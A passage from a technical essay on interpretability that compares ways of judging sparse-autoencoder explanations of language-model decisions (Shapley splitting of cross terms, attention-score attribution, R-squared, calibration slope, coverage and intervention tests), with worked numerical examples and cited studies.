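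In the example, the features' share of the total depends heavily on the convention. The features alone have a squared size of 14, but removing them from the score lowers the sum of squares by 30, from 36 to 6. Their share could therefore be anything from 14/36 to 30/36, and the slope's 22/36 is halfway between.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues justify the halfway point with the Shapley value from game theory, which adds the parts one at a time, credits each with the increase in variance when it joins, and averages that credit over all possible orders. The credit depends on the order because the later of any two parts gets their whole cross term. Each part of a pair comes later in half of the orders, so on average it gets half of the cross term. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that a part's average credit equals its covariance with the total. The same argument works for raw products,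 since it uses only the expansion of a squared sum. In the example, the features' credit is 14, 22 or 30 depending on the order, and averages 22.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one method of division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, parts that always add the same amount get equal shares, a part that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares of a sum of two quantities are the sums of the separate shares. Anyone who rejects the equal split must reject one of these conditions or the decision to divide squared scores at all. A researcher could reasonably treat the parts unequally here and add the error last, because the error is by definition what remains after the explanation. The features and the bias would then together get 26 of the 36 instead of 30, and the error would get 10 instead of 6.

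A similar problem arises when statisticians divide R-squared. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, measure how much each input to a regression adds to its R-squared on new data, with variation measured around zero. In their small example, three inputs together reach 0.92. The first adds between 0.23 and 1.25, depending on which inputs are already in the model. Averaged over all orders of adding the inputs, the three shares are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. These shares require much more computation than shares of a decision score, because Bell and colleagues refit the regression for every subset of inputs, whereas the contributions in a decision score are fixed. They also note that the order doesn't matter when the inputs are uncorrelated. For decision scores, the corresponding condition is that all cross terms are zero, and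 each share is then the part's squared size divided by Σ y².

The objection is serious for anyone who interprets the shares as a division of variance, and more serious if they also treat the shares as causes. It is weaker against Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's interpretation, in which a share is how much a part grows, on average, as the score grows. The slope measures this for each part separately, so it requires no decision about cross terms.

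### Attention scores

The same rule applies to choices inside the network. An attention head computes a query vector from the current position in the text and a key vector from each position it can attend to. The attention score for each key is its dot product with the query, divided by a constant. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which determine how much information the head copies from each position.

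The query and key vectors are linear functions of activations, apart from normalisation, so an autoencoder can split each into features, bias and error. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) multiply out the two sums to get terms that add up to the attention score, then list the terms by size. They call this a QK attribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* writes out the four combinations of features and bias but leaves out the error. Including the error for both vectors gives nine combinations.

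Suppose an attention head compares only one number from each position, and each number is the sum of 3 from the features, 1 from the bias and 1 from the error. Both numbers are then 5, so the attention score is 5 × 5 = 25, ignoring the constant divisor.

| | Key: features | Key: bias | Key: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: features | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Query: bias | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Query: error | 3 | 1 | 1 |

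With a single pair of positions, each block's share is its value divided by 25. Over many pairs, each block's share is the sum of its value times the score, divided by the sum of the squared scores. The nine shares add up to 1 by the same proof as before.

An attention score multiplies two numbers, so their errors of scale multiply too. The features and the bias recover 80% of each number, but the four blocks without error add up to only 16 of the 25, or 64% of the score. The block that multiplies features by features accounts for 36%. An autoencoder that seems adequate for decision scores can therefore leave much of the attention scores unexplained.

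Only differences between positions' attention scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. A score of zero therefore does not mean a tie. The three blocks in the key-bias column depend on the query but not on which position the head compares it with, so they have almost no influence on where the head attends, even though they make up 5 of the 25 in the table. They don't cancel exactly because normalisation rescales each position differently and because the model, like many current models, encodes positions by rotating the keys.

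For this reason, the difference between two attention scores more closely resembles a decision score. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, decomposes such a difference. The prompts mention two people, and the head attends more to the name that should come next than to the other. The study replaces the key with the difference between the two names' keys, and splits the query and this difference by the parts of the model that produced them. A score difference of zero means both names receive equal attention, so a line through the origin is justified for the same reason as in a choice between two answers.

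Differences between scores also reveal preferences that arise from suppression. In *HeadVis*, a tool for studying attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested a head on 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The cause appears to be low scores for the country's own cities. Their keys point away from the country's query, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, while the similarity is close to zero for cities elsewhere. Attributing only the foreign city's score could miss this, because the most important terms are in the other cities' scores.

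The bias on the query side does not cancel, and it can have a clear meaning. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. In the heads that attend to the correct option, "correct answer" features on the key side interact with both the query's bias and its features for answering multiple-choice questions. They conclude that these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing one. Counting the bias as unexplained would hide the tendency that is present in every context.

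Negative terms are also informative. For a question about whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads responds to a match between an object and its stated property, and another responds to a mismatch. The interaction between the yellow and banana features raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. The interaction between red and banana has the opposite effect.

The feature block divides into pairs, each with one query feature and one key feature. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the method is practical only if a few of them dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) found that one pair interacts much more strongly than any other in the head it examined. It separated the average query and key from what is specific to each position, then split the specific parts into features using a crosscoder, a relative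 of the sparse autoencoder. Kamath and colleagues found several independent pairs in other heads. When the prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", one pair matches the name Mary with the token that followed it earlier, and another matches features for the names of aunts and uncles on both the query and key sides.

The shares of feature pairs do not directly give the shares of single features. Splitting each pair's share equally between its query feature and its key feature would be a second convention, in addition to the equal split of cross terms.

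*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) avoids pairs by splitting only the query. It projects the query onto the directions for one group of features, then projects what remains onto the directions for the next group, and treats the rest as unexplained. Any overlap between the two groups counts towards the first, as the paper notes. Slopes fitted to fixed contributions don't depend on the order of the groups, but they do depend on how the autoencoder has already divided overlapping information among its features.

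*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* also normalises each feature separately when it ranks features by their interactions with a head. In 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, the rankings were close to those without normalisation, with average rank correlations of at least 0.88. This approximation can roughly preserve a ranking, but shares calculated from it would no longer add up to 1.

High shares on a set of examples also do not establish a head's general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as 1 and 776. Attributions on individual examples paired a feature for the token 1 with features for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

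## The case for variance explained as a measure of total error

A reconstruction predicts the model's decision score, and people usually judge predictions by how far they miss. R-squared measures this by adding up squared errors, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel as they can in the calibration slope. The argument for R-squared is that a high value limits the size of the errors, whatever their cause, whereas the slope can be 1 with errors of any size.

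### Squared error on a fixed scale

A squared error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary. A typical error of 1 logit is small if the scores range from −20 to 20, but large if they range from −1 to 1. R-squared accounts for this by dividing the squared error by the variation of the actual scores. For this reason, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains an autoencoder on an image model's activations, uses explained variance as its main measure of reconstruction.

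R-squared is 1 if every reconstruction is exact, and 0 if the total squared error is the same as from always predicting the average score. It has no lower limit. Many papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus R-squared. As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, FVU exceeds 1 when a reconstruction does worse than always predicting the average.

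R-squared can be converted into a typical error. The root-mean-square error, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the actual scores, is √(1 − R-squared). This is 10% for an R-squared of 0.99, 32% for 0.9 and 50% for 0.75. R-squared therefore cannot be high when typical errors are as large as the variation in the model's decisions. A high R-squared also limits the number of large errors. Every error above one standard deviation adds more than the variance to the sum of squared errors, so with an R-squared of 0.9, at most 10% of cases can have an error that large.

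The uncentred form also limits how much of Σ y² can come from cases where the reconstruction favours the wrong answer. In these cases the reconstruction and the actual score have opposite signs, so the error is at least as large as the score. If uncentred R-squared is 0.9, they can account for at most 10% of Σ y². There could still be many of them if the model's preferences were weak, but the reconstruction cannot reverse many strong preferences.

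A wrong scale, scatter and a constant offset in the reconstructed scores each lower R-squared, so one error cannot cancel another. Anyone who uses these scores in place of the actual ones takes on all three errors, and R-squared measures their total.

### Variance explained in autoencoder research

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders routinely report variance explained, but usually for whole activations rather than decision scores. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, calls it R². *Aligned Training* (2026) reports it alongside recovered cross-entropy, which measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstructions replace its activations. Recovered cross-entropy is 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it does no better than with all activations set to zero.

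*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes explained variance as sensitive to systematic failures that affect large parts of the activation space. It contrasts this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the original and rebuilt activations but ignores their sizes. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, uses the number of active features and the recovered loss as its core measures. Its code also calculates the relative reconstruction bias, the measure of shrinkage that Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced. Measures of both scale and total error are therefore already available for activations.

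A high variance explained for activations can be misleading, however. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models, most of which have a few extremely large values in their activations. These values make the activations vary mainly along one direction, the first principal component. If this direction has a share w of the total variance, then

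FVU = w × FVU(along the direction) + (1 − w) × FVU(everywhere else)

The autoencoders rebuilt the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 99.9%, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. The overall FVU understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

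In some models the problem comes mostly from the first token of each text. Leaving out that token reduced the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan therefore also trained autoencoders on activations with the main direction removed, then added it back. This lowered the error outside the main direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

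These results weaken the case for R-squared more when it is computed on whole activations than when it is computed on decision scores. A decision score depends on only one direction, so good reconstruction of other directions cannot raise its R-squared. A few cases with extreme scores can still dominate both this R-squared and the slope.

R-squared also depends on how much weight each case gets. On one set of measurements, Khodagholi and Yousefi's gene-silencing network had an R-squared of +0.005 with equal weight on each measurement, but −0.329 with equal weight on each group of related studies. They conclude that the choice of weights, not the model, determines the sign. An R-squared reported for an explanation also applies to a particular mix of prompts.

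### Different formulas with the same name

A decision score is a single number, but an activation has many dimensions, so researchers have generalised R-squared to activations in several ways. The total-variance formula adds up the squared errors over all samples and dimensions, then divides by the total squared distance from the average activation. Delisle and Tan, *Aligned Training* and *SynthSAEBench* all use it. A second formula calculates the same ratio separately for each sample and averages the ratios. A third calculates R-squared for each dimension and averages the results.

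Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs four two-dimensional activations: (6, 0), (−6, 0), (2, 1) and (−2, −1). It reproduces the first dimension perfectly but always outputs zero for the second.

| Formula | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 − 2/82 | 0.98 |
| Average of ratios per sample | 1 − (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 | 0.90 |
| Average over dimensions | (1 + 0)/2 | 0.50 |

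The total-variance formula gives the highest value because the lost dimension varies little. The average over dimensions weights both equally, so it shows that one is missing completely.

The formulas also differ in whether they count constant errors. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sum variances over dimensions but use the variance of the errors instead of their average square. Taking a variance subtracts the average error first. If every reconstruction in the example were exact except for an extra 3 in the first dimension, this formula would give 1, while the total-variance formula would give 1 − 36/82, or 0.56.

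Two of these differences also apply to decision scores. In the three whale cases, R-squared was 0.91, but computing a ratio for each case and averaging the ratios gives 0.86. If a case's actual score equalled the average, its ratio would have a denominator of zero. The variance-of-errors formula would not count a constant push towards yes as error. A researcher who wants R-squared to measure total error should therefore square the errors themselves and add them up before dividing.

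Mixing formulas for variance explained has already led to a wrong conclusion. Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, compared autoencoders with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. Heimersheim calculated the values for clustering but took those for autoencoders from a public website, which calculated a ratio for each sample and then averaged the ratios. At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, as much as autoencoders with over 100 active features. With one formula for both methods, and after a smaller correction, clustering explained 72% to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than more accurate ones.

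Heimersheim also found that the two formulas give roughly proportional values of FVU across autoencoders, with a different ratio for each layer. Either formula therefore usually works for ranking autoencoders on the same layer, as long as every value is computed with the same formula.

### When the slope and R-squared are equal

The slope equals uncentred R-squared whenever no rescaling can reduce the squared error. A reconstruction that a researcher fits directly to the decision score meets this condition, so the choice between the two measures disappears. Suppose each feature has an adjustable weight, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise Σ (y − ŷ)². Multiplying the whole reconstruction by 1 + t is one of the possible adjustments, and the error is then Σ (y − ŷ − tŷ)². At the minimum, a small change in t cannot reduce this sum, so its derivative at t = 0 must be zero:

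−2 Σ ŷ(y − ŷ) = 0, and therefore Σ ŷy = Σ ŷ²

Using this in the formula for uncentred R-squared gives

uncentred R-squared = 1 − (Σ y² − 2Σ ŷy + Σ ŷ²) / Σ y² = Σ ŷy / Σ y² = slope

In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, the features contributed 3, 2, 0 and −1. If these contributions alone are used as the reconstruction, the slope is 0.61 and the uncentred R-squared is 0.83. Least squares would multiply the contributions by 22/14, which raises both measures to 0.96. If the fit includes an intercept, the same argument shows that ordinary R-squared equals the slope of a line with an intercept.

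Autoencoder features generally don't meet this condition, because training fits them to whole activations. Suppose an autoencoder has no overall shrinkage, meaning that no rescaling would bring its reconstructions closer to the original activations. The cross terms between reconstruction and error then sum to zero over all directions, but the individual terms don't have to be zero. The term in the direction of the decision can be positive if negative terms in other directions balance it, and the slope and uncentred R-squared then differ.

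The equality also holds only on the data used for the fit. When a researcher applies the fitted weights to new prompts, the best multiplier for those prompts may not be 1, and the two measures can differ again.

When least squares makes the slope equal R-squared, a slope of 0.96 means that the squared errors add up to 4% of the total of the squared scores. If the reconstruction is produced another way, only R-squared still has this meaning. Someone used to reading slopes from fitted models might therefore overestimate the accuracy of an explanation with a slope near 1.

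### What squared correlation leaves out

Squared correlation is easy to confuse with R-squared, because the two are equal for a least-squares fit with an intercept. For other reconstructions, R-squared is never higher and can be much lower. Rearranging the formula of Geertsema and Geertsema, with correlation ρ, ratio of spreads α and offset β, shows why:

R-squared = ρ² − (α − ρ)² − β²

The first term is the squared correlation, the second is the loss from the wrong scale, and the third is the loss from an offset. The squared correlation is therefore the R-squared that a reconstruction could reach after the best rescaling and shift.

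R-squared can be much lower than the squared correlation. Suppose the actual scores are 4, 2, −2 and −4, and each rebuilt score is three times the actual one plus 5, giving 17, 11, −1 and −7. The points lie on a straight line, so the squared correlation is 1. But the errors are 13, 9, 1 and −3, so R-squared is 1 − 260/40, or −5.5.

Naveh, Miller and Keinan (2026), in *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk*, chose R-squared over correlation because it penalises bias and errors of scale. Their model takes gene activity measured in a mixed tissue sample and predicts the proportion of each cell type and the activity of particular genes within each type. The median R-squared was 0.82 for the proportions and 0.19 for the logarithm of gene activity.

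Squared correlation is appropriate if a later step will correct the scale and offset. There is no such step when a researcher tests whether contributions in logits add up to a decision. The explanation assigns a specific number of logits to each feature, so tripling them all makes every number wrong.

### Errors that a good slope can hide

Medical researchers have criticised reporting only a slope. In *Validation of clinical prediction models*, Stevens and Poppe (2019) reviewed 33 papers from 2016 and 2017 that used a calibration slope to validate a model. In 17 of them, the slope was the only measure of calibration.

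To show the danger, they took an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home. Its slope on a validation dataset was 1.015. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered equation overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but its slope was still 1.015.

Stevens and Poppe also used results from 12 validations of a model for deep vein thrombosis. The slope had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the model predicted the right overall number of cases, but a correlation of 0.95 with how well the model ranked patients by risk. They conclude that the slope measures spread, Cox's own word for it, and that researchers should stop calling it a calibration slope.

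These clinical slopes usually come from a line with an intercept, and only one of the 33 papers fixed the intercept at zero. A line through the origin is a stricter test, but its slope still misses a constant offset when the actual scores add up to zero. If the actual scores are 4, 2, −2 and −4 and every reconstruction is 3 too high, the slope is exactly 1. R-squared is only 0.10, and the third reconstructed score is 1 instead of −2, which favours the wrong answer.

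Stevens and Poppe recommend reporting the intercept or another measure of overall calibration together with the slope, but Goldstein and colleagues show that the slope and intercept together can still miss poor calibration. For a model of patients' survival, a calibration curve plots the fraction of patients whose event occurred by a predicted time against the fraction that the model expected, and a perfect model's curve is the diagonal. Goldstein and colleagues drew curves that no well-calibrated model could produce, yet the best-fitting line for each has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, because a curve can cross the diagonal several times and its deviations above and below can cancel in the fit.

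The same cancellation can occur between groups of prompts. It happens, for example, if an explanation reconstructs scores at 1.5 times their actual size for questions about animals and at 0.5 times for questions about cities, and the sum of the squared actual scores is the same in both groups.

| Group | Actual scores | Rebuilt scores | Slope | Uncentred R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4, −2 | 6, −3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
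| Cities | 2, −4 | 1, −2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | | | 1 | 0.75 |

The slope across all four cases is a perfect 1, but every score is wrong by half its size. If the factors were 2 and 0, the slope would still be 1 and uncentred R-squared would be 0, with the explanation accounting for nothing in one of the groups. If they were 3 and −1, the reconstructed score would point to the wrong answer in half the cases. The slope would again be 1, but uncentred R-squared would be −3.

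This weakens the earlier argument that a slope of 1 shows nothing is missing on average. Here the dictionary may lack features for cities and exaggerate those for animals, and both faults are systematic rather than noise. R-squared shows that something is wrong even if no one has guessed the relevant groups in advance.

### The slope as a share, not a measure of accuracy

A defender of the slope can reply that it was meant to measure the average share of the model's preference that the explained parts supply, and was never meant to measure accuracy. In the table above, the explained parts supply 150% in one group and 50% in the other, so 100% is the correct average. Stevens and Poppe object to the slope's name and to its use on its own, but still recommend it as one of several statistics.

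This is a good answer to the objection that the slope gives a false result, but it also means that an average share of 100% doesn't show that the explanation is right about any particular decision. In the table, the explanation is wrong about all four decisions. A claim that an explanation reproduces a model's decisions therefore also needs a measure of error.

R-squared, however, is 0.75 for both groups in the table. A researcher who suspects that the two kinds of question differ can fit a separate slope to each to see which scores are too large and which are too small.

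## The case for checking single decisions and interventions

An explanation can do well on both the slope and R-squared and still get most decisions wrong. Suppose the actual scores in five cases are 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the reconstructed scores are 10, −1, −1, −1 and −1. The products of the paired scores add up to 96 and the squared actual scores to 104, so the slope is 0.92. The squared errors add up to 16 and the squared distances of the actual scores from their average to 64.8, so R-squared is 0.75. The reconstructed score has the wrong sign, and so gives the wrong answer, in four of the five cases.

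The one strong preference produces both values, because squaring gives it nearly all the weight. If the first score and its reconstruction were 30 instead of 10, the slope would be 0.99 and R-squared 0.98, with the same four decisions wrong. Those four decisions are not near-ties, since at a score of 1 the model gives yes a probability of 73% and no 27% (counting only these two answers). The reconstruction swaps these probabilities.

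Testing an explanation one decision at a time shows whether it matches each decision, but even a perfect match in every case would not show what caused the decisions. Finding the cause takes experiments that change the model's activations.

### Judging each case before averaging

Sign agreement is the fraction of cases in which the reconstruction and the actual score have the same sign, and so favour the same answer. It is 20% in the example. The relative error of a case is |y − ŷ| / |y|, the size of the error divided by the size of the actual score. It is 0 in the first case and 200% in each of the others.

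He and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of cases with the right sign and a relative error below 50%. The second condition implies the first, because a reconstruction with the wrong sign always has a relative error above 100%, so coverage is the fraction of cases in which ŷ/y lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

Many of their 8,009 logit differences came from the same case with different wording or context, so they kept each case's variants together when resampling for confidence intervals. Coverage was 76.5% over all six models. In individual models it ranged from 71.6% to 81.2%, which was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points above the best of six simpler ways to approximate the same token weights. Sign agreement over all the models was 92.6%, so in about 16% of cases the reconstruction favoured the same answer as the model but got the strength of the preference wrong by at least half.

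High sign agreement is fairly easy to reach. One of the simpler methods approximates the token weights with 256 principal components, the directions along which the weights vary most. It favoured the right answer in 78% of cases, but its coverage was only 25%.

Close decisions are the hardest to reconstruct. He and colleagues used reconstructed weights of Qwen3.5 models to choose the next token on ordinary web text. The reconstruction chose the same token as the original model in 82% to 84% of cases. In 63% to 67%, it also kept the order of the top two tokens and had a relative error below 50%. When the original model preferred its top token by at least 2 logits, the reconstruction chose the same token in 97% to 100% of cases and met the stricter criteria in 84% to 96%. The calibration slope therefore gives the least weight to the decisions that an explanation is most likely to get wrong.

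Coverage also varies by subject. For Qwen3.5-2B, it was 100% on 50 comparisons from a benchmark about reading contracts, but 60% on 50 from a benchmark about insecure code. An average over both would hide how much weaker the explanation is for code.

A reconstruction can explain more variance yet preserve fewer of a model's decisions. The large dictionary that He and colleagues used for the smaller Gemma 4 model explained 83% of the variance in the token weights but kept the model's top token on only 33% of activations. A dictionary half as large, with half as many active features, explained 71% of the variance but kept the top token on 62% of activations. In the other seven models, the larger dictionary improved both figures. This is only indirect evidence against R-squared for decision scores, since the variance here is in the token weights.

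Relative error has the same weakness near ties as the plain ratio ŷ/y. If the actual score is 0.1 and the reconstruction is 0.2, the relative error is 100%. For some of their results, He and colleagues add 0.5 logits to the denominator, which reduces this error to 17%. But a reconstruction of −0.1, which has the wrong sign, would then also have an error below 50%, so the separate condition on the sign becomes necessary.

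Sign agreement and coverage are also summaries over cases, and the 50% limit is a choice. Their advantage is that each case is scored before it is counted, so a strong preference can't make up for several wrong decisions. But a coverage of 76% doesn't show which cases make up the other 24%, so explaining a particular decision requires the numbers for that decision.

### Running only the explained parts

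A reconstruction adds up contributions recorded during an ordinary run. A more demanding test runs the model again with only the explained parts working and measures the decision score. Dividing this score by the full model's score gives the logit-difference recovery. If the correct answer leads by 4 logits in the full model and by 3 with the explained parts alone, the recovery is 75%.

Mechanistic Validity's reference page *D02 — Logit Diff Recovery* calls logit difference recovery the most widely reported measure of whether a circuit (a set of connected model parts) is faithful to the full model. The page counts a recovery of 95% to 105% as a full explanation of the model's preference. A value above 110% suggests that the explanation leaves out parts that push towards the wrong answer.

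For a single prompt, recovery resembles the ratio ŷ/y, but its numerator comes from a new run of the model with some parts missing. Their absence changes the later layers' outputs and the normalisation scale, which a reconstruction holds at their original values.

Recovery over many prompts also weights cases differently from the slope. Dividing the total score of the explained parts by the total score of the full model gives each case's ratio a weight of y instead of y². If the five reconstructions in the opening example came from running the explained parts alone, the recovery would be 6/14, or 43%, compared with a slope of 0.92. Averaging the five ratios would give −60%. A reported recovery is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how they averaged the cases. Dividing the totals also works only if the scores mostly have the same sign, which is why researchers usually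 subtract the wrong answer's logit from the correct one's.

### Replacing and restoring activations

Another test, the one behind recovered cross-entropy, runs the whole model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use this test to put an upper limit on the original model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the limit is the sum of three terms:

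- the loss of the model when it runs on reconstructions that use only features from a fixed pool, collected on separate texts
- the average change in loss from replacing the activation with its full reconstruction
- the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, multiplied by the range of possible losses

The limit counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which it was for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave much lower limits, because the reconstructions were more accurate there and the rest of the model amplified their errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

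Doing better than uniform guessing is a weak standard, because a model can lose much of its ability and still meet it. The test also averages the loss over all the tokens in a text, so changes at different tokens can cancel. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal take the absolute change for each text, which only prevents an increase in one text from offsetting a decrease in another. They make no claim about what single features mean or cause.

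Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the autoencoder features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then altered the prompts, for instance by adding irrelevant context or changing the format. Under every kind of alteration, the classifiers still ranked harmful and harmless prompts well, scoring above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions changed.

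For each prompt and kind of alteration, Mei and Ma used five altered versions to find the features, usually about 20, that repeatedly changed in the same direction. They then reset these features to their values for the original prompt on ten other altered versions. This reversed 72.2% of the classification errors for Gemma and 71.8% for Llama.

The same features reproduced the changes in the classifiers' scores with an R-squared of only about 0.58 and 0.63. Features that account for only part of a change can still reverse an error, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the score ends up. Suppose an alteration moved a prompt's score by 4 units, from 3 units on the correct side to 1 unit on the wrong side. If the selected features account for 2.5 of those 4 units, resetting them puts the score 1.5 units on the correct side. Checking single decisions can therefore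 make an explanation look better than its R-squared suggests, as well as worse.

The classifiers are linear, so resetting a feature changes their score by exactly the amount the feature had contributed. Mei and Ma did not pass the restored features back through the language model, so the results show what drove the classifiers' errors but not how the model would have behaved.

### Why matching scores don't identify causes

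Suppose a decision score is the sum of the strengths of two features, which are equal in every test prompt. An explanation that leaves out the second feature and doubles the strength of the first reproduces every score exactly, so its slope, R-squared, sign agreement and coverage are all perfect. But it implies that removing the first feature would bring the score to zero, when the score would only halve.

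Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Numbers calculated only from a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention would do. The proof adds a term to the function that turns activations into outputs. This term is zero for every activation in the data but varies along a direction in which the data doesn't. Every observed output therefore stays the same, but a change in that direction can have any effect. In the two-feature example, that direction is the difference between the features' strengths, which is always zero.

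Checking interventions matters most for explanations that researchers fit to data. When an autoencoder is applied to the final activation, the model's own weights give the direction d, so the effect of removing a feature is known except for the change in the normalisation scale. At earlier layers, or when researchers use a regression instead of the model's weights, perfect agreement on ordinary prompts does not establish the effects of interventions.

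Guo and colleagues compared two ways to predict how removing a single feature changes a model's output, using four combinations of model and autoencoder. One method used a linear probe, which is a regression of the output on the feature's activation, and the other used the gradient of the output. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe uses only the feature's activation at the last position in the text, so it predicts no change when the feature is inactive there, even if the feature matters at an earlier position.

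One example from Guo and colleagues is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A statistical test on ordinary runs ranked one feature as the most important for the task, but removing it barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. They chose the example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

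### When other parts compensate

A part's contribution can also overstate its effect because later layers can compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured the logit of the model's most likely token minus the average of all logits.

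McGrath and colleagues distinguish two effects of such a replacement. The direct effect is the change in the logit when every other part keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later layers recompute their outputs. They also add up the changes in the later layers' own contributions and call the sum the compensatory effect.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention layer that contributes 2 logits would then lower the final logit by only about 0.6. The slope of about 0.7 in this experiment relates the compensatory effect to the direct effect. It's easy to misread as the ratio of total to direct effect, which is about 0.3.

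Compensation was also predictable. For layer 23 of 32, the regression explained 92% of the variance, which shows that compensation closely follows the direct effect. The slope is still needed to show that the compensation is incomplete.

McGrath and colleagues found two causes. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal. In others, late multilayer perceptrons that normally push down the preferred token pushed it down less. In the ordinary run, the contributions add up to the right total because they include the negative contributions of these perceptrons. But a layer's large positive contribution doesn't show how much the output depends on that layer if another layer partly cancels it.

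Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in several families of models, on text like that used for training. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. In some cases it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't use the 70% from Chinchilla to correct results for other models or single cases.

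Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the normalisation scale alone. Removing a head usually makes the final activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. With an original scale S and a new scale S′, they derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 0.51 and the change in scale adds 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. The same formula holds for the difference between two logits, where the effect of the scale depends on how strong the preference is. If the difference is 2 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, the change in scale adds only 0.04, and removing the head lowers the difference by 0.47.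 The normalisation scale therefore hides much less in close decisions.

When an autoencoder reads the final activation, no later layer can compensate, so this scale is the only source of self-repair. For features in earlier layers, self-repair comes from both the scale and later layers.

### Do interventions test the model or damage it?

Defenders of summary measures can reply that an intervention puts the model in a situation it never meets in practice, so its response may reveal more about the damage than about how it normally reaches a decision. With self-repair, for example, McGrath and colleagues themselves ask which part is responsible for an output, the layer that produces it in the intact model or the layers that take over when that layer is removed. If the question is how the intact model arrived at its score, recorded contributions answer it directly.

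The results also depend on what replaces the removed output. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M with zeros, with its average, or with its output on other text. On the tokens where the head contributed most, zeros reduced the normalisation scale every time, the average did so in 98.75% of cases, and output from other text did so in 90.66%. For another head in the last attention layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

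Steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, can also take the model far from ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues found that typically almost all of the change lay outside the range of variation in their data. However, they compared each change with at most 11 prompts, which can vary in at most 10 directions out of thousands. A larger sample might include some of the missing directions.

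Using outputs from other prompts reduces the problem because the model does produce those outputs, though not together with the rest of the current activation. Restoring the values from an unaltered version of the same prompt, as Mei and Ma did for their classifiers, stays even closer to ordinary inputs.

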